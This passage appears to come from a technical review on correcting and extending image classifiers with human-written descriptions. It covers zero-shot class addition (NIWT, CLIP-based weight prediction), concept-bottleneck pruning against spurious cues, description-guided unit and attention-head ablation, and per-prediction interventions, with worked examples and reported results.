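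The classifier has to choose among all the classes, seen and unseen. This is harder than choosing among the unseen ones alone, because the new classes compete with old ones that had training pictures, dozens for each bird and usually hundreds for each animal. The usual summary is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on unseen classes, u, and on seen classes, s:

H = 2us / (u + s)

NIWT's best result on birds was 31.5% accuracy on new classes (u) and 44.9% on classes seen in training (s), so the harmonic mean was H = 2 × 31.5 × 44.9 / 76.4 = 37.0. A classifier that never predicted a new bird could have s = 90 and u = 0, which gives an ordinary average of 45 but a harmonic mean of 0.

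Before using any descriptions, the researchers trained two ImageNet networks, VGG16 and ResNet101, on photographs of the seen classes. In one version they updated all the weights (fine-tuning), and in the other they updated only the readout. They compared NIWT with two methods that learn to match descriptions with a network's late-layer features. They tuned these baselines on the test set, which gave them an unfair advantage, but chose NIWT's settings on separate validation classes. The table gives H when the descriptions are attributes.

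| Network | Weights trained on seen classes | Birds: NIWT | Birds: best baseline | Animals: NIWT | Animals: best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | All | 37.0 | 36.0 | 48.1 | 38.2 |
| VGG16 | Readout only | 26.7 | 31.6 | 36.1 | 42.6 |
| ResNet101 | All | 27.7 | 34.5 | 40.5 | 34.9 |
| ResNet101 | Readout only | 17.3 | 34.4 | 27.5 | 42.3 |

NIWT wins three of the eight comparisons, all of them with a fine-tuned network. Its lead on animals shrinks from 9.9 points to 5.5 if the baseline uses its best network. Still, the wins are probably real, because the baselines were tuned on the test set, which favors them. The 31.5% accuracy on unseen birds is also far above the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 species.

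The descriptions never update the lower layers, so success depends on how well those layers already suit the domain. In three of the four pairs of networks, fine-tuning on the seen classes roughly doubled accuracy on the unseen classes. With ResNet101, for example, accuracy on unseen animals rose from 21.6% to 42.3%. Units tuned to 150 kinds of bird are apparently more useful for recognizing another 50 than units tuned to ImageNet's mixture of dogs, vehicles and furniture.

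VGG16 on animals is an exception. Its unseen accuracy was higher without fine-tuning (43.8% against 35.3%), and H was lower only because seen accuracy fell from 75.5% to 30.7%. The network seems to have assigned too many pictures of old classes to the new ones, which is a problem with the scale of the new readout weights more than with missing concepts.

An expert who wants to add a class without retraining therefore needs a network already trained on similar classes. Adding a new bird to a bird classifier is realistic, but adding a new skin condition to a general-purpose network would be much less promising.

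### Where the description loses information

The map from descriptions to importances is the weakest part of the method. On validation classes, the predicted and actual importances had rank correlations of only 0.2 to 0.5. Some error is unavoidable, because the map makes one prediction per class while the actual importances vary between photographs. But importances for photographs of the same class correlated at 0.817, so most of the error comes from the map.

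The map from descriptions to units also has to be learned from little data. The researchers held out five seen classes to decide when to stop training, which leaves 35 distinct animal descriptions with 85 attributes each, and 145 bird descriptions with 312 attributes each. Many different maps would fit this data equally well. For example, if every striped animal in the training set also had hooves, the data would not show which units corresponded to stripes.

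The fitting of the readout looks much more robust. Selvaraju and colleagues recovered the seen animals' own readout weights exactly from their true importances, and accuracy fell only slightly when they added random noise ten times as large as the importances' average size. This test may understate the harm from a faulty map, because a faulty map makes the same mistake every time, while random noise tends to cancel out over many examples. The choice of pictures also mattered less than one might expect. On birds, H was 38.1 with photographs of the seen classes, 37.0 with ImageNet photographs and 30.2 with pure noise.

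Free-form text did worse than attributes. With captions, H on birds was 23.6 for the fine-tuned VGG16 and 23.8 for ResNet101. The researchers encoded the captions crudely, by converting each word to a word2vec vector (a list of numbers learnt from how words are used in text) and averaging the vectors for each species. Averaging discards word order, so "a white breast and a red crown" becomes identical to "a red breast and a white crown", even though these are different birds and probably need different units.

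The captions were also very different from what an expert would supply, which would be a sentence or two. People wrote ten captions for each individual photograph, including those of the unseen birds, which comes to about 590 per species. A better text encoder might have raised the scores, but replacing hundreds of captions with one short description might well have lowered them. The attributes are closer to a completed questionnaire than to an explanation.

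The choice of layer made an even larger difference. On animals with VGG16, H was 48.1 at the last convolutional layer (conv5_3), 39.3 and 35.5 at two earlier ones, and below 24 at the earliest the researchers tried. The drop at earlier layers makes sense if early units respond to edges and colours, which are too simple to correspond to "has hooves". After the convolutional layers, H was 40.2 at the first fully connected layer (fc6) and only 1 at the second (fc7), which feeds the readout.

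At fc7, the score is o_c = w_c · a plus a constant, so its gradient with respect to each activation is the corresponding readout weight. Predicting importances at this layer means predicting the readout weights directly, without going through lower units. Selvaraju and colleagues took the failure at fc7 as support for using lower layers, though they added that a linear map might be too limited to make the prediction. Later results suggest that predicting the weights directly can work.

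The researchers also fitted a map in the opposite direction, from importances to attributes, and used it to name units automatically. For a correctly classified image of a yellow-headed blackbird, the most important units had names that matched the regions they responded to. For some misclassified images, a unit named after a specific part of the bird responded to any yellowish area.

### What has replaced it

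*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, describes CLIP's text encoder as a network that generates the weights of a linear classifier from text. The text encoder does in one pass what NIWT does in three steps. But CLIP's image encoder was trained with captions from the start, so CLIP's success is weak evidence that classes can be added to a network trained without text.

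Other methods, such as *GenZSL* (2025), generate artificial activations for the unseen classes and train a classifier on them alongside real activations for the seen ones. These methods don't need to map words to individual units.

The closest successors to NIWT predict readout weights directly. *Image-free Classifier Injection for Zero-Shot Classification* (Christensen, Mancini and colleagues, 2023) trains a small network on pairs of seen-class descriptions and readout weights, with 150 pairs for the birds. Given the description of a new class, the network then predicts its readout weights. The method uses no images, even to choose its settings. With attributes as descriptions, H reached 56.5 on birds and 51.6 on animals.

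Part of this improvement may come from a better starting network. Their ResNet101 classified about 88% of the seen birds correctly before they added any classes, compared with 60.6% for the fine-tuned ResNet101 in the NIWT experiments. The loss function also mattered. When they trained a simple version to minimise squared error, it never recognised an unseen bird and H was 0.0, but switching to a cosine loss raised H to 49.5. The loss function doesn't explain NIWT's failure at fc7, though, because NIWT already used a cosine loss.

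Some of the new classes were still coarse. The network labeled only 5% of the tree sparrow photographs as tree sparrows, and most of the rest as other sparrows. The description was enough to identify most of these birds as sparrows, but not to tell the species apart.

Christensen and colleagues also tested a network trained only on ImageNet, using CLIP's text embeddings as descriptions. It identified 27.8% of the unseen birds, even when choosing only among the unseen species. For animals it reached 86.1%, higher than the network trained on the 40 seen animals, because ImageNet includes many animals and supplied 1,000 pairs to learn from instead of 40. The results depended on the domain, as NIWT's did, even though this method is later and stronger.

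Heyden, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, replace the small network with a formula. Let the columns of Z be CLIP's text embeddings for the seen classes and the columns of W their readout weights. For a new description with embedding z, the readout weights are

ŵ = WZᵀ(ZZᵀ + λI)⁻¹z

where I is the identity matrix and λ, usually 1, limits how far the formula trusts rare features of the descriptions. The result is always a weighted mixture of the seen classes' readouts. A mule, for example, might come out as part horse and part donkey. H was 60.9 on animals and 46.9 on birds, so the formula beats Christensen's method on the first and loses on the second. Since the map is linear, a lack of capacity is unlikely to be the whole reason for NIWT's failure at fc7, although CLIP embeddings are also much richer inputs than attribute lists.

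The formula makes it possible to measure in advance how far a description goes beyond what the map has learnt. Heyden and colleagues split z into a part that a combination of seen-class embeddings can reproduce and a remainder. The length of the remainder, ρ, runs from 0 to 1. The formula ignores the remainder, as would any linear map fitted to the same classes. Among the unseen animals, the blue whale had the largest ρ, and its predicted weights were furthest from those of a classifier retrained with blue whale pictures. Dolphins and giraffes had a ρ close to zero, and their predicted weights were almost right. A low ρ doesn't guarantee success, because the network may lack units for the concept even when the text is familiar.

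Heyden and colleagues also found that, for animals, a description gave about the same accuracy as two labelled photographs of the new class. Adding photographs kept raising accuracy steeply up to about five, so an expert who can find five would do better to supply those. Rephrasing the descriptions changed accuracy by up to about eight points, which is a lot for an expert who writes only one.

### Is the description doing the work?

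Unlike an attribute list, a written description may include the name of the class, and a model such as CLIP may then recognise the name and make little use of the rest. Moayeri and colleagues, for instance, used category names to turn frozen ImageNet networks into new classifiers. The best network reached 85% on a 17-way task with categories such as "insects" and "carnivores", but most networks barely beat chance on digits. The categories were groupings of ImageNet's own classes, so the result shows that a frozen network can support new groupings, but it doesn't test whether an expert's description could define them.

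Pham, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PEEB*, tested how much a CLIP classifier depends on names to identify the 200 bird species. With names and descriptions, it was right 53.78% of the time. When they randomly swapped the descriptions between species but kept the names, accuracy fell only to 52.88%. With the correct descriptions and no names, it fell to 5.89%. *Real Classification by Description* (2024) found that removing names significantly reduced accuracy on six fine-grained data sets, and *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) reports 15% accuracy from descriptions alone. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), leaving the names in also hides any consistent relationship between how well the descriptions fit the pictures and how accurate the classifier is.

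Pham and colleagues' own classifier uses no bird names. It finds 12 parts of the bird in the picture, compares each with a written description of that part, and adds up the 12 scores. Its accuracy was 64.33%, but swapping the descriptions at random reduced this to 0.88%, close to guessing, which shows that the classifier relies on the words. The researchers added the eastern bluebird by copying the indigo bunting's 12 descriptions and rewriting the ones for throat and wings. Without further training, the classifier then correctly identified an eastern bluebird in a photograph that it had previously labelled an indigo bunting.

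However, Pham and colleagues fine-tuned this classifier's image encoder on nearly 300,000 bird photographs, because training only the part that matches pictures to text, with everything else frozen, gave poor accuracy. Most, if not all, of the 200 test species appear in those photographs, so the 64.33% doesn't measure performance on new species.

The swapping test would be easy to run on NIWT or its successors. A researcher would give a frozen bird classifier one expert description per new species, without the species' name, then shuffle the descriptions and measure how much accuracy drops. None of these studies reports that experiment. The closest is the 2018 caption test, which scored 23.6, but it used hundreds of captions per species and had no shuffled control.

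## Can naming a misleading cue correct a biased classifier?

An expert is more likely to want an existing class corrected than a new one added. Suppose every table in a classifier's training photographs had a dog beside it. The classifier may learn to recognise tables partly by the dog and then miss tables without one. Once someone names the misleading cue ("the dog shouldn't matter"), an editor can set the dog concept's weight to zero or switch off the units that detect dogs. In studies that measured how much accuracy could be gained, such edits achieved up to about half of that gain.

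### A readout made of named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a model that first scores named concepts, such as "dog" and "wood", and then predicts the answer from those scores alone. The original design builds in the concepts during training, which requires concept labels for the training pictures. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, add the bottleneck to an already trained network.

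They freeze the network and find one direction per concept. One way is to fit a concept activation vector to 50 pictures with the concept and 50 without. If the frozen network is CLIP's image encoder, they can skip the pictures and use CLIP's text embedding of the concept's name. The score of concept i for picture x is

sᵢ = f(x) · cᵢ / ‖cᵢ‖²

where f(x) is the frozen representation and cᵢ is the concept's direction. A new linear readout then gives each class the score Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ + b. A penalty during training pushes most of the weights to zero, so a person has only a short list to read. In a skin classifier with eight concepts, the largest weights for "malignant" belonged to blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks, which dermatologists also treat as warning signs.

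The new readout replaces the old one, so an expert who edits the bottleneck is correcting a substitute for the original classifier, and the substitute is sometimes noticeably less accurate. On the skin lesions that the network had been trained for, AUROC fell only from 0.963 to 0.947, but on a second collection of lesions it fell from 0.821 to 0.736. With 170 concepts for telling apart 100 kinds of object, accuracy dropped from 70.1% to 52.0%. Using 527 concepts from CLIP's text encoder raised it to 60.0%, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues consider CLIP less reliable for specialised concepts such as blue-whitish veils.

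### Pruning and rescaling

Suppose the readout for "table" has weights of 0.6 for dog, 0.3 for legs and 0.1 for wood. Pruning sets the dog's weight to 0. The researchers then multiply the remaining positive weights by

1 + (sum of removed weights) / (sum of remaining weights)

which is 1 + 0.6/0.4 = 2.5 here. The weights for legs and wood become 0.75 and 0.25, so the total is still 1.

A hypothetical example shows why the second step matters. A photograph contains a table and no dog, so "legs" and "wood" score 1 and "dog" scores 0. The rival class "computer" scores 0.7.

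| Readout for "table" | Dog | Legs | Wood | Score for "table" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Computer |
| Pruned | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Computer |
| Pruned and rescaled | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.0 | Table |

Pruning alone doesn't change how this photograph is classified, because the dog concept already contributed nothing. In practice, concept scores are rarely exactly zero and can be negative, so pruning may help a little. Rescaling gives the legitimate concepts enough weight for their class to compete with the others.

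Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the edit on ten changes of setting. In one, the classifier learnt tables from photographs with dogs and then had to recognise tables in photographs with cats. Each time, the researchers knew which concept was misleading and removed it. Average accuracy was 0.656 before the edit, 0.686 after pruning, and 0.750 after pruning and rescaling. Fine-tuning on pictures from the new setting raised accuracy from 0.656 to 0.859. Pruning and rescaling achieved a little under half of that gain without those pictures.

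The effect varied widely across the ten cases. For cars that appeared with cats in training and with dogs in the test, the full edit raised accuracy from 0.62 to 0.84, as much as fine-tuning did. For beds that appeared with dogs in training and with cats in the test, the edit left accuracy at 0.76, while fine-tuning raised it to 0.92. Pruning without rescaling lowered accuracy in three cases, but pruning with rescaling raised it in eight and left it unchanged in two.

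These figures probably cover only the class whose setting changed, because nearly all of them are multiples of 0.02, as they would be for 50 pictures. If so, the gain may come partly from the edited classifier answering "table" more often, since rescaling raises the "table" score of any picture with legs or wood in it. Rescaling the weights without removing the dog would have tested this.

### A second path for the cue

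To recover the accuracy lost in the conversion, the researchers also built a version with a residual path. It adds a second linear readout, r, which sees the whole representation instead of the concept scores:

score = (Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ + b) + r(f(x))

The method fits the bottleneck first, freezes it, and then trains r to correct the remaining errors. On the 100 kinds of object, this raised accuracy from 52.0% to 68.0%, close to the original 70.1%.

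However, r can also use the dog, because f(x) includes the activations that carry the dog's direction. Every training photograph of a table still has a dog in it, so training doesn't discourage r from relying on those activations. If the bottleneck gives the dog a weight of 0.6 and r adds the equivalent of 0.2, pruning lowers the total from 0.8 to 0.2. The classifier therefore still uses the dog, even though the expert sees a zero next to "dog".

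The results fit this explanation. In the same ten tests, pruning and rescaling raised the residual version's accuracy from 0.657 to 0.713, a smaller gain than the bottleneck's. Retraining r after the edit would probably make the problem worse, because the pruned bottleneck makes more errors on the training pictures and r can easily correct them by using the dog. Subtracting the dog's direction from f(x) before it reaches r might help, but only to the extent that this one direction captures what the network computes about dogs. The melanoma classifier that stayed sensitive to artefacts after losing 40 neurons may have had a similar problem.

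### Letting people choose the concepts

In the ten tests, the researchers already knew what to remove. They also ran a study in which 30 volunteers had to work out what to remove as they each edited classifiers in nine scenarios. In one scenario, every training picture of a keyboard also contained a cat, but the test pictures of keyboards did not.

Volunteers saw a list of the five classes and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class, and selected which concepts to remove. They did not know the misleading cue, and they saw no accuracy figures until they had finished all nine scenarios. However, the instructions gave them a hint by suggesting that they might remove concepts that seemed completely unrelated to the class. On average, they removed 3.65 concepts and spent 34 seconds on each scenario.

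| How the concepts were chosen | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| No edit | 0.620 |
| At random from the same ten | 0.604 |
| By the volunteers | 0.719 |
| By a program with access to test results | 0.740 |
| No concepts removed; fine-tuned on the new setting | 0.824 |

The random choice is a good control because it removed as many concepts as the volunteers did, from the same list. It lowered accuracy, so the volunteers' judgement accounts for the improvement. The volunteers also did nearly as well as the program, which removed whichever concept helped most on the test pictures. All 30 volunteers improved accuracy on average, though only eight did so in every scenario.

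Two scenarios account for almost half of the average gain. Accuracy on keyboards rose from 0.52 to 0.79, and accuracy on cars, which had appeared with snow in training, rose from 0.62 to 0.78. Accuracy on televisions, which had appeared with fireplaces, rose only from 0.42 to 0.46, while fine-tuning reached 0.88. Even the program reached only 0.48 on televisions, so removing concepts from that list probably could not have solved the problem.

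With the residual path included, the volunteers' edits raised accuracy on keyboards by about 27 percentage points and accuracy over all five classes from 0.764 to 0.811. The gain on keyboards alone would have raised the overall figure by about 5.4 points, slightly more than the actual 4.7. The other four classes therefore lost less than one point each on average, far less than if the classifier had simply started to answer "keyboard" to everything.

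The residual path did much less harm in this study than in the ten controlled tests. With the path, accuracy rose from 0.642 to 0.736, almost the same gain as without it. One possible reason is that the volunteers removed several concepts instead of one. Another is that this study used concepts from CLIP's text encoder, which may have left less for the residual path to learn.

The volunteers were machine-learning practitioners and researchers, and the scenarios involved everyday objects. Anyone can see that a cat is not part of a keyboard, but deciding whether a pigment pattern is a legitimate sign of melanoma requires training. The volunteers also chose concepts from a list instead of writing explanations, so nobody had to match a sentence to a concept. If someone had typed "ignore the cat", a program would have had to find "cat" in the list, and perhaps also "whiskers" and "fur" if the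 list contained them. The list can also omit the misleading cue, because it shows only concepts with positive weights. In a skin classifier with a single score for "malignant", a ruler that counted against melanoma would not appear.

*Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a text classifier whose explanations users can edit in their own words. The classifier compares each review with a small set of stored example sentences, called prototypes, and shows the closest one as its explanation. A user who finds the explanation poor can remove the prototype or replace it with a new sentence. In one example, "They offer a bad service" replaces "They literally treat you like you are bothering them. No customer service skills." as the explanation for a negative review. The classifier then uses the new sentence in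 its decisions, but as an example of a class, so an instruction such as "ignore the brand name" would have no obvious place among the prototypes.

### Training again after the edit

Rescaling replaces further training with a simple formula. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues did train the model further, after crowdworkers had judged its units by their word clouds.

The researchers compared the workers' answers with how the readout used each unit. If a word cloud is full of phrases such as "love my" but the readout counts the unit towards negative reviews, the unit is suspect. In a first experiment, ten workers rated each cloud on a five-point scale from clearly positive to clearly negative. For a unit that the readout used as evidence of a negative review, "clearly positive" scored −2 and "clearly negative" scored 2. The researchers ranked the 30 units by average score and split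 them into three groups of ten, so that they could disable the worst group, or the best one for comparison.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues report that people using the method improved classifiers trained on biased data and ones whose test data differed from their training data. One test applied a classifier trained on clothing reviews to music reviews. Further training after a deletion lets the bias term and the remaining weights adjust, which deletion alone does not. But the training data still contain the misleading cue, so any other unit that carries it can gain weight, as the residual path can.

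*A Graphical Framework for Knowledge Exchange between Humans and Neural Networks* retrains the network instead of keeping its representation frozen. It presents a class as a graph of visual parts. The graph for "school bus" includes a patch of foliage, presumably because many of the training photographs showed buses in front of trees. A person can replace the foliage with a more relevant part. A second network then learns to follow the corrected graph, and further training transfers its behaviour into the original network's weights. Retraining can change computations that an edit to the readout does not affect, but the rest of the representation may change along with the part the person wanted to correct.

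### Switching off units that detect text

The edits so far change weights in a readout. Another approach is to describe every unit in words, search the descriptions for the misleading cue, and switch off the units that match. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, using their system MILAN to write the descriptions.

MILAN represents each unit by the 15 images that activate it most, with a mask over the region responsible. A captioning model then proposes descriptions of what those regions have in common. The researchers had trained it on about 60,000 descriptions that people wrote for 20,000 units in seven networks. Captioning models tend to favour vague phrases that suit almost any unit, so MILAN picks the description d with the highest value of

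log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

Here p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe the regions E with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d regardless of the unit. Suppose p(d | E) and p(d) are 0.30 and 0.20 for "objects", and 0.25 and 0.01 for "words and letters". With natural logarithms, the scores are −0.88 and −0.47, so MILAN chooses "words and letters", even though "objects" is the more likely description of E.

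For the test, the researchers took 1,000 training photographs for each of ten ImageNet classes and printed the correct class name in the corner of half of them. A network trained on these photographs could learn to rely on the name instead of the object. In the test photographs, the name in the corner was random and usually wrong. The network classified 58.8% of them correctly, compared with 69.9% of photographs without the misleading text.

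MILAN described 300 of the 1,024 units examined with the words "text", "word" or "letter". The researchers removed each of these units on its own and measured the loss of accuracy on validation photographs, which resembled the training data. Then they switched off some of the 300, one after another, starting with those whose removal had reduced accuracy least.

Switching off 13 units produced the largest gain in accuracy on the misleading photographs, 4.9 percentage points. As a control, the researchers ranked all the units by the same measure, regardless of their descriptions, and switched them off in turn. That improved accuracy by less than one point, so the descriptions identified units that were unusually helpful to remove.

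The 4.9-point gain somewhat overstates what the edit would achieve in practice, because the researchers could identify 13 units as the best stopping point only by using the misleading test photographs. When they used validation accuracy to decide, they stopped at eight units and gained 3.1 points. Text in the corner had lowered the network's accuracy by 11.1 points, so the eight-unit edit recovered 28% of the loss and the 13-unit edit recovered 44%.

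The order of removal may have limited the gain. Half of the validation photographs probably had the correct name printed on them, as in the training set. The units that the network relied on to read those names would therefore have looked valuable, and the procedure would have removed them only after the text detectors that the network used least. Ranking the units on photographs without text would avoid this problem, but someone would have to know about the flaw and collect such photographs.

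This was also an easy cue to name. Three keywords were enough to find it, and the researchers had put it there themselves.

### Switching off CLIP's location heads

In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) ran a similar test on CLIP, using a cue it had learned on its own. They used versions of CLIP that encode images with a vision transformer, which cuts each image into patches and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which combine information from the patches and add the results to a running total. The final total becomes CLIP's representation of the image.

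Because the representation is a sum, the researchers could measure each head's direct contribution to it. Almost all the direct contributions that mattered came from the last four attention layers. In the medium-sized model, ViT-L, those layers have 64 heads in total. Each head's contribution lies in the space that CLIP uses for both images and text, so a program can compare it with sentences.

To describe a head, the program records the head's contributions for many images and starts with 3,498 candidate sentences, most of them general image descriptions written by ChatGPT. It picks the sentence whose direction accounts for the most variation in the contributions. It then subtracts that direction from the contributions and the remaining sentences, so that it doesn't choose several sentences for the same variation, and repeats the search. Keeping only what 60 sentences per head could express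 lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 75.25% to 72.77%, so the sentences covered most of what the heads contributed.

Some heads have an obvious theme. The top sentences for one were "Urban park greenery", "Cozy home interior" and "Urban subway station", which suggests that it detects locations. Other heads have no obvious theme, such as one whose list includes dogs, a bridge and the letter R. The researchers read the lists and assigned the roles by hand.

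The researchers tested the edit on Waterbirds, a dataset of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. CLIP often mistakes a landbird on water for a waterbird. They replaced each location head's direct contribution with its average. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. For comparison, they also switched off ten random heads, repeated this five times, and kept the best result.

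| Model, from smallest to largest | Unedited | Best of five random choices | Location heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| ViT-L | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
| ViT-H | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

Choosing heads from descriptions raised ViT-L's accuracy by 25 points, a large improvement that required no training or labelled birds. However, the best random choice of heads raised the same model's accuracy by ten points, so only about 15 of the 25 points clearly depend on choosing location heads. For the other two models, the advantage over the best random choice was five to six points.

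Removing the cue also reduced accuracy where the cue had helped. In ViT-H, accuracy on landbirds over water rose from 71.0% to 87.9%, but accuracy on waterbirds over water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%, because the water had been evidence for the right answer. A clinician who removes a cue that is usually right can expect a similar tradeoff, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the cue is wrong in practice.

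In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeated the edit and again found gains on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 49.7% to 62.3% for ViT-B, from 44.5% to 61.8% for ViT-L and from 50.3% to 58.7% for ViT-H. The 17-point gain for ViT-L was smaller than the earlier 25 points, but still substantial.

The edit did harm on CounterAnimal, a set of ordinary photographs of 45 animal classes, some against usual backgrounds and some against unusual ones. Accuracy on the animals with unusual backgrounds fell by between 1.3 and 3.6 points in all three models. The accuracy gap between usual and unusual backgrounds also widened, so the edited models seemed to depend on the background more than before. Results on pasted birds may not carry over to photographs of animals in their actual surroundings. The location heads may also carry information that helps to recognise animals.

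Yeo and colleagues propose choosing the heads from the model's errors instead of from descriptions. They use pictures in which the background conflicts with the bird, and compare the heads' contributions when CLIP is wrong with those when it is right. Heads that stand out in the wrong answers are candidates for removal. The method also strengthens the heads that recognise the birds themselves, using a language model's list of differences between waterbirds and landbirds.

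Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds reached 71% to 75% in all three models, and accuracy on CounterAnimal rose by 0.2 to 1.1 points. The comparison with the hand-labelled heads is not quite fair, because most of the improvement on Waterbirds came from strengthening the useful heads, which the earlier edit didn't do, and the new method needs pictures labelled for both bird and background. With guessed background labels, it still did about as well on the two larger models, but on ViT-B it did no better than the hand-labelled heads.

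Their analysis also suggests why a description can lead to the wrong unit. In ViT-L, one head stood out in the errors, and a different head contributed most to recognising backgrounds. Switching off the background head made CLIP much worse at telling land from water. Switching off the one that stood out in the errors affected this far less, and seemed to weaken the link between the background and the bird. A person who writes "ignore the background" wants to remove that link, but a search for "background" finds the head that recognises backgrounds.

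This difference did not appear for gender. The same heads detected gender and linked it to occupations. Yeo and colleagues searched a collection of faces for words such as "evil". In two of the three models, switching off the heads chosen by description reduced the gender imbalance in the results exactly as much as switching off those chosen from errors. In the third, ViT-H, switching off the heads chosen by description made the imbalance slightly worse.

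## Can words change a single prediction as it is made?

An edit to the readout applies to every later prediction, but an expert may want to correct only one. Suppose a radiologist notices that a "bone spur" on one knee X-ray is only a flaw in the image. She wants the classifier to ignore the spur when it regrades this knee, but still count bone spurs on the next X-ray. Her correction only has to be right about one image, but someone has to notice every mistake and correct it separately.

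### Turning a hint into a change of activations

In *Guide Me*, Rupprecht, Laina and colleagues (2018) tried this with a network for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class such as "sky" or "person" to every pixel of a photograph. The user looks at the network's first attempt and types a hint, such as "there is a person in the top right". A small second network, the guide, turns the hint into numbers that adjust the main network's activations at one layer. The remaining layers then produce a new segmentation.

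The activations at that layer form a block A, with one value for each row h, column w and channel c. The guide changes each value to

A′(h, w, c) = (1 + α_h + β_w + γ_c) · A(h, w, c) + b_c

Here α_h strengthens or weakens a row, β_w a column and γ_c a channel, while b_c adds a constant to a channel. If all of them are zero, nothing changes. If only γ_c is nonzero, a value of −1 switches the channel off and a value of 1 doubles it. Suppose a channel for people has an activation of 0.5 in the top right of the picture, where α_h = 0.2, β_w = 0.3, γ_c = 1 and b_c = 0. The activation rises to (1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 1) × 0.5 = 1.25. Where α_h and β_w are zero, the same activation would rise only to 1.0.

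A layer with 32 rows, 32 columns and 1,024 channels has about a million activations, and a guide that set each one separately would easily overfit. The formula needs only 32 + 32 + 1,024 = 1,088 multipliers, plus the constants.

The researchers trained only the guide, which consists of a recurrent network that reads the hint word by word and a linear layer that converts its final state into α, β, γ and b. The segmentation network and the word embeddings stayed frozen.

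A program wrote the hints by comparing the network's first attempt with the correct segmentation. It divided the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and listed the classes that were missing or wrongly present in each cell. It then picked one of these mistakes, favouring those whose correction would help most, and filled in a template such as "find the person", along with a location. During training, pixels of the class in the hint counted fully, pixels that were already right counted half, and other mistakes did not count. This taught the guide to fix what the hint mentioned without damaging the rest.

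### How much a hint helped

The experiment used 10,000 photographs with 182 classes. The researchers trained the segmentation network on 4,500 photographs and the guide on another 4,500, and kept 1,000 for testing. They scored each class by dividing the overlap between its predicted and true regions by the total area the two cover, then averaged the scores over the classes. One hint raised the average from 30.5% to 36.5%. Training the segmentation network on all 9,000 training photographs would have raised it only to 30.8%, so the guide's extra training data do not explain the gain.

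However, each of these hints named a class that was in the picture but the network had missed. The hints therefore revealed part of the answer, while an expert's explanation gives a reason for it. A useful control would be to raise the named class's final score directly, without changing any internal activations.

Hints that asked the network to remove a class helped less. At one layer, "find" hints raised the score to 36.0% and "remove" hints to only 32.6%. Rupprecht and colleagues attribute the difference to ambiguity, since "remove the sky" doesn't specify what should replace it. "Ignore the ruler" is similarly ambiguous because it doesn't specify what should count instead.

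A second hint raised the score slightly, but further hints lowered it. In a test that mixed both types, the score was 34.0% after one hint, 35.0% after two, 34.2% after three and 31.4% after four. The guide had trained only on single hints, and repeated adjustments amplified some channels too much. Some single hints also failed. Given a hint about a missing surfboard, the guide strengthened the activations in the right place, but not enough for "surfboard" to score higher than "sea".

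The researchers also tested a version without a trained guide. The user gives the true class of one pixel, and a program starts from zero and searches for values of α, β, γ and b that make the network classify that pixel correctly. On an easier dataset, 20 of these labels raised an older network's score from 62.6% to 81.0%. This suggests that the frozen layers can support large corrections, though the user has to label pixels instead of describing the mistake.

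### Overwriting a concept score

An expert can correct a concept bottleneck without a guide, because each named concept already has a score that the expert can overwrite. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested this on knee X-rays in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their model scored ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and used the scores to predict arthritis severity on a scale from 0 to 3. Replacing two of the predicted scores with values that radiologists had recorded reduced the typical error (the root mean square error) from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

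For bird photographs, the concept scores were logits, unbounded numbers that a formula converts into probabilities. No logit value naturally means "present" or "absent", so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of each concept's training scores for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several randomly chosen groups of concepts.

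The benefit depended on how the readout was trained. A readout trained on true concept values did best when every score was corrected, and slightly worse than the others when none was. Readouts trained on the model's own predicted scores showed the reverse pattern, because they had not been trained on true values. In one model trained with little priority on concept accuracy, inserting the true values slightly increased the error, because its scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

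These models learn their concepts during training, so they don't show that an existing network can be corrected. Koh and colleagues doubted that it could. A probe, a small model trained on a network's activations, can predict a concept, but they thought it was unclear how to edit the activations to change only that concept.

### The smallest change that gives the expert's value

In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) propose a method that doesn't retrain the network. They train a probe on a small set of images with concept labels, then make the smallest change to the network's activations that makes the probe output the expert's value.

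In the simplest case, the probe is linear and reads the concept as w · z, where z is the network's activations at some layer. The expert supplies a value c, and the program looks for the activations z′ closest to z for which w · z′ = c. Any change to z can be split into a part along w and a part at right angles to it. The second part makes the change longer without affecting the reading, so the shortest change is a multiple of w. Setting z′ = z + kw gives

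w · z + k|w|² = c

and solving for k gives

z′ = z + (c − w · z) w / |w|²

For example, let z = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8). The probe's reading is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and |w|² is 1. If the expert's value c is 0, the program subtracts 2w = (1.2, 1.6), which leaves z′ = (0.8, −0.6). The new reading is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. This is the same as subtracting a concept's direction, but other values of c can also strengthen a concept that the network missed.

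In practice, the probe predicts probabilities for many concepts together, and a probability never reaches exactly 0 or 1. Laguna and colleagues therefore minimise

λ × (the probe's error against the expert's values) + (the distance from z to z′)
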